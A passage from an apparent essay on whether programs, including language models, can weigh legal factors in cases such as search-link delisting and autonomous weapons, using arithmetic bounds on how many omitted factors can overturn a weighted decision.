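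A language model comes closest to having an open list of factors. It can process a whole newspaper report and detect a home address even though nobody created a field for addresses. This removes much of the difficulty of an endless list, at least for facts that appear in the text. The developers then have to find out whether the model gives the address enough weight, and whether it still does when the report also has an unusual feature they never tested.

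Finally, developers can narrow the field of use. The delisting program could decide only requests from private individuals about old, minor offences that they committed as adults, and refer everything else to a reviewer. Each yes-or-no factor that the developers fix in this way halves the number of cases:

| Factors left open | Possible cases | Pairs of factors |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 435 |
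| 20 | 1,048,576 | 190 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 45 |

A person can check 1,024 cases in a week or two. The ICRC similarly narrows the field for weapons when it recommends restricting their targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. A warship's status seldom changes, but a hotel is a military objective only under certain conditions, such as when it houses troops. However, the table counts only listed factors, and narrowing the field works less well if an unlisted factor can still matter within it.

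### When an omission is harmless

Suppose a program adds up weights, and the reasons for removing a link total 12 while the reasons for keeping it total 8. If no omitted factor weighs more than 1, three omissions can't change the result. Even if all three count for keeping the link, the totals are 12 and 11. Four omissions can produce a tie, and five can reverse the result. More generally, if the winning side leads by $M$ and each of $k$ omitted factors weighs at most $m$, the result is safe whenever

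$$k \cdot m < M$$

Omitting infinitely many factors won't change a decision if enough of them are so trivial that their total weight is less than the winning option's lead. If the omitted factors weigh 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, each half as much as the one before, they never add up to more than 2, so they can't overturn a lead of 4.

The bound also assumes the worst case, in which every omitted factor favours the losing side. If sixteen factors with a weight of 1 are missing and each is equally likely to favour either side, they reverse a lead of 4 in 10.5% of cases and produce a tie in another 12.2%. But omissions are seldom random, and the missing factors will tend to favour access, because requesters describe their own troubles in detail while hardly anyone writes in for people who may search for the name next year.

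On Alexy's nine-grade scale, by contrast, one overlooked interference could reverse any verdict reached with one principle on each side, equal abstract weights and certain evidence. The largest possible lead in such a case is 256 to 1, as when someone is imprisoned for life for dropping a cigar stub, and an overlooked interference worth 256 would raise the losing side to 257. The same is true on the scale of 1, 2 and 4, where an overlooked interference worth 4 would turn 4 against 1 into 4 against 5.

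Developers can recover a bound by checking specifically for serious omissions. The three serious grades on the longer scale are worth 64, 128 and 256. If that check has reliably excluded them, an overlooked factor is worth at most 32. A result of 128 against 16 has a lead of 112, so it withstands three omissions, which total at most 96, but four could overturn it. It is therefore better to ask what terrible thing the list might be missing than to add dozens of minor factors.

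Landmines, which the ICRC counts as simple autonomous weapons, show what happens without such a check. An anti-personnel mine responds to one factor, the presence or touch of a person, whether or not that person is a child. A 1997 treaty bans these mines for the states that have joined it.

An omitted fact can also change the result by altering the weight of a listed factor, even if the fact has no weight of its own. Suppose 6 of the 12 points for removing the link come from the requester's fear of losing a job, and the program has no record that the requester has since retired. Retirement is no reason to keep the link, but it cancels those 6 points, so keeping the link wins by 8 to 6. If a factor changes sides, the gap between the totals changes by twice its weight. For example, if something worth 3 points for removal should count 3 for keeping the link, the totals go from 12 and 8 to 9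 and 11. The bound therefore holds only if the developers also know how much an omitted fact can change the weights of the listed factors.

### The regress remains

The claim about an endless list fails because a decision can be right while ignoring any number of features that together have little weight. Interactions between features are a more serious difficulty because developers can't prove that they have found all the important ones. They can still find many of them by narrowing down the candidates and testing unusual cases, and most of the billion combinations never need separate treatment.

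These remedies don't end the regress, because each depends on the same kind of judgment as assigning a grade. Somebody has to judge whether any omitted factor weighs more than 1, whether a new request is similar enough to the old ones, or whether an area contains civilians. The ICRC's example of the stolen weapons shows that even "civilian" can be hard to apply, since the thief's protection depends on a motive. More detailed grades don't help. Zając describes a proposal to classify both civilian harm and military advantage as marginal, moderate or substantial, and objects that commanders would then argue about the word "moderate" instead of "excessive".

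Human judges face the same regress. They stop giving reasons when nobody disputes the last one, and they can resume when somebody does. A program stops at whatever its developers or training data supplied. If a requester disputes that the loss of privacy was moderate, the formula can show the result of rating it serious, but a person has to decide whether it was serious.
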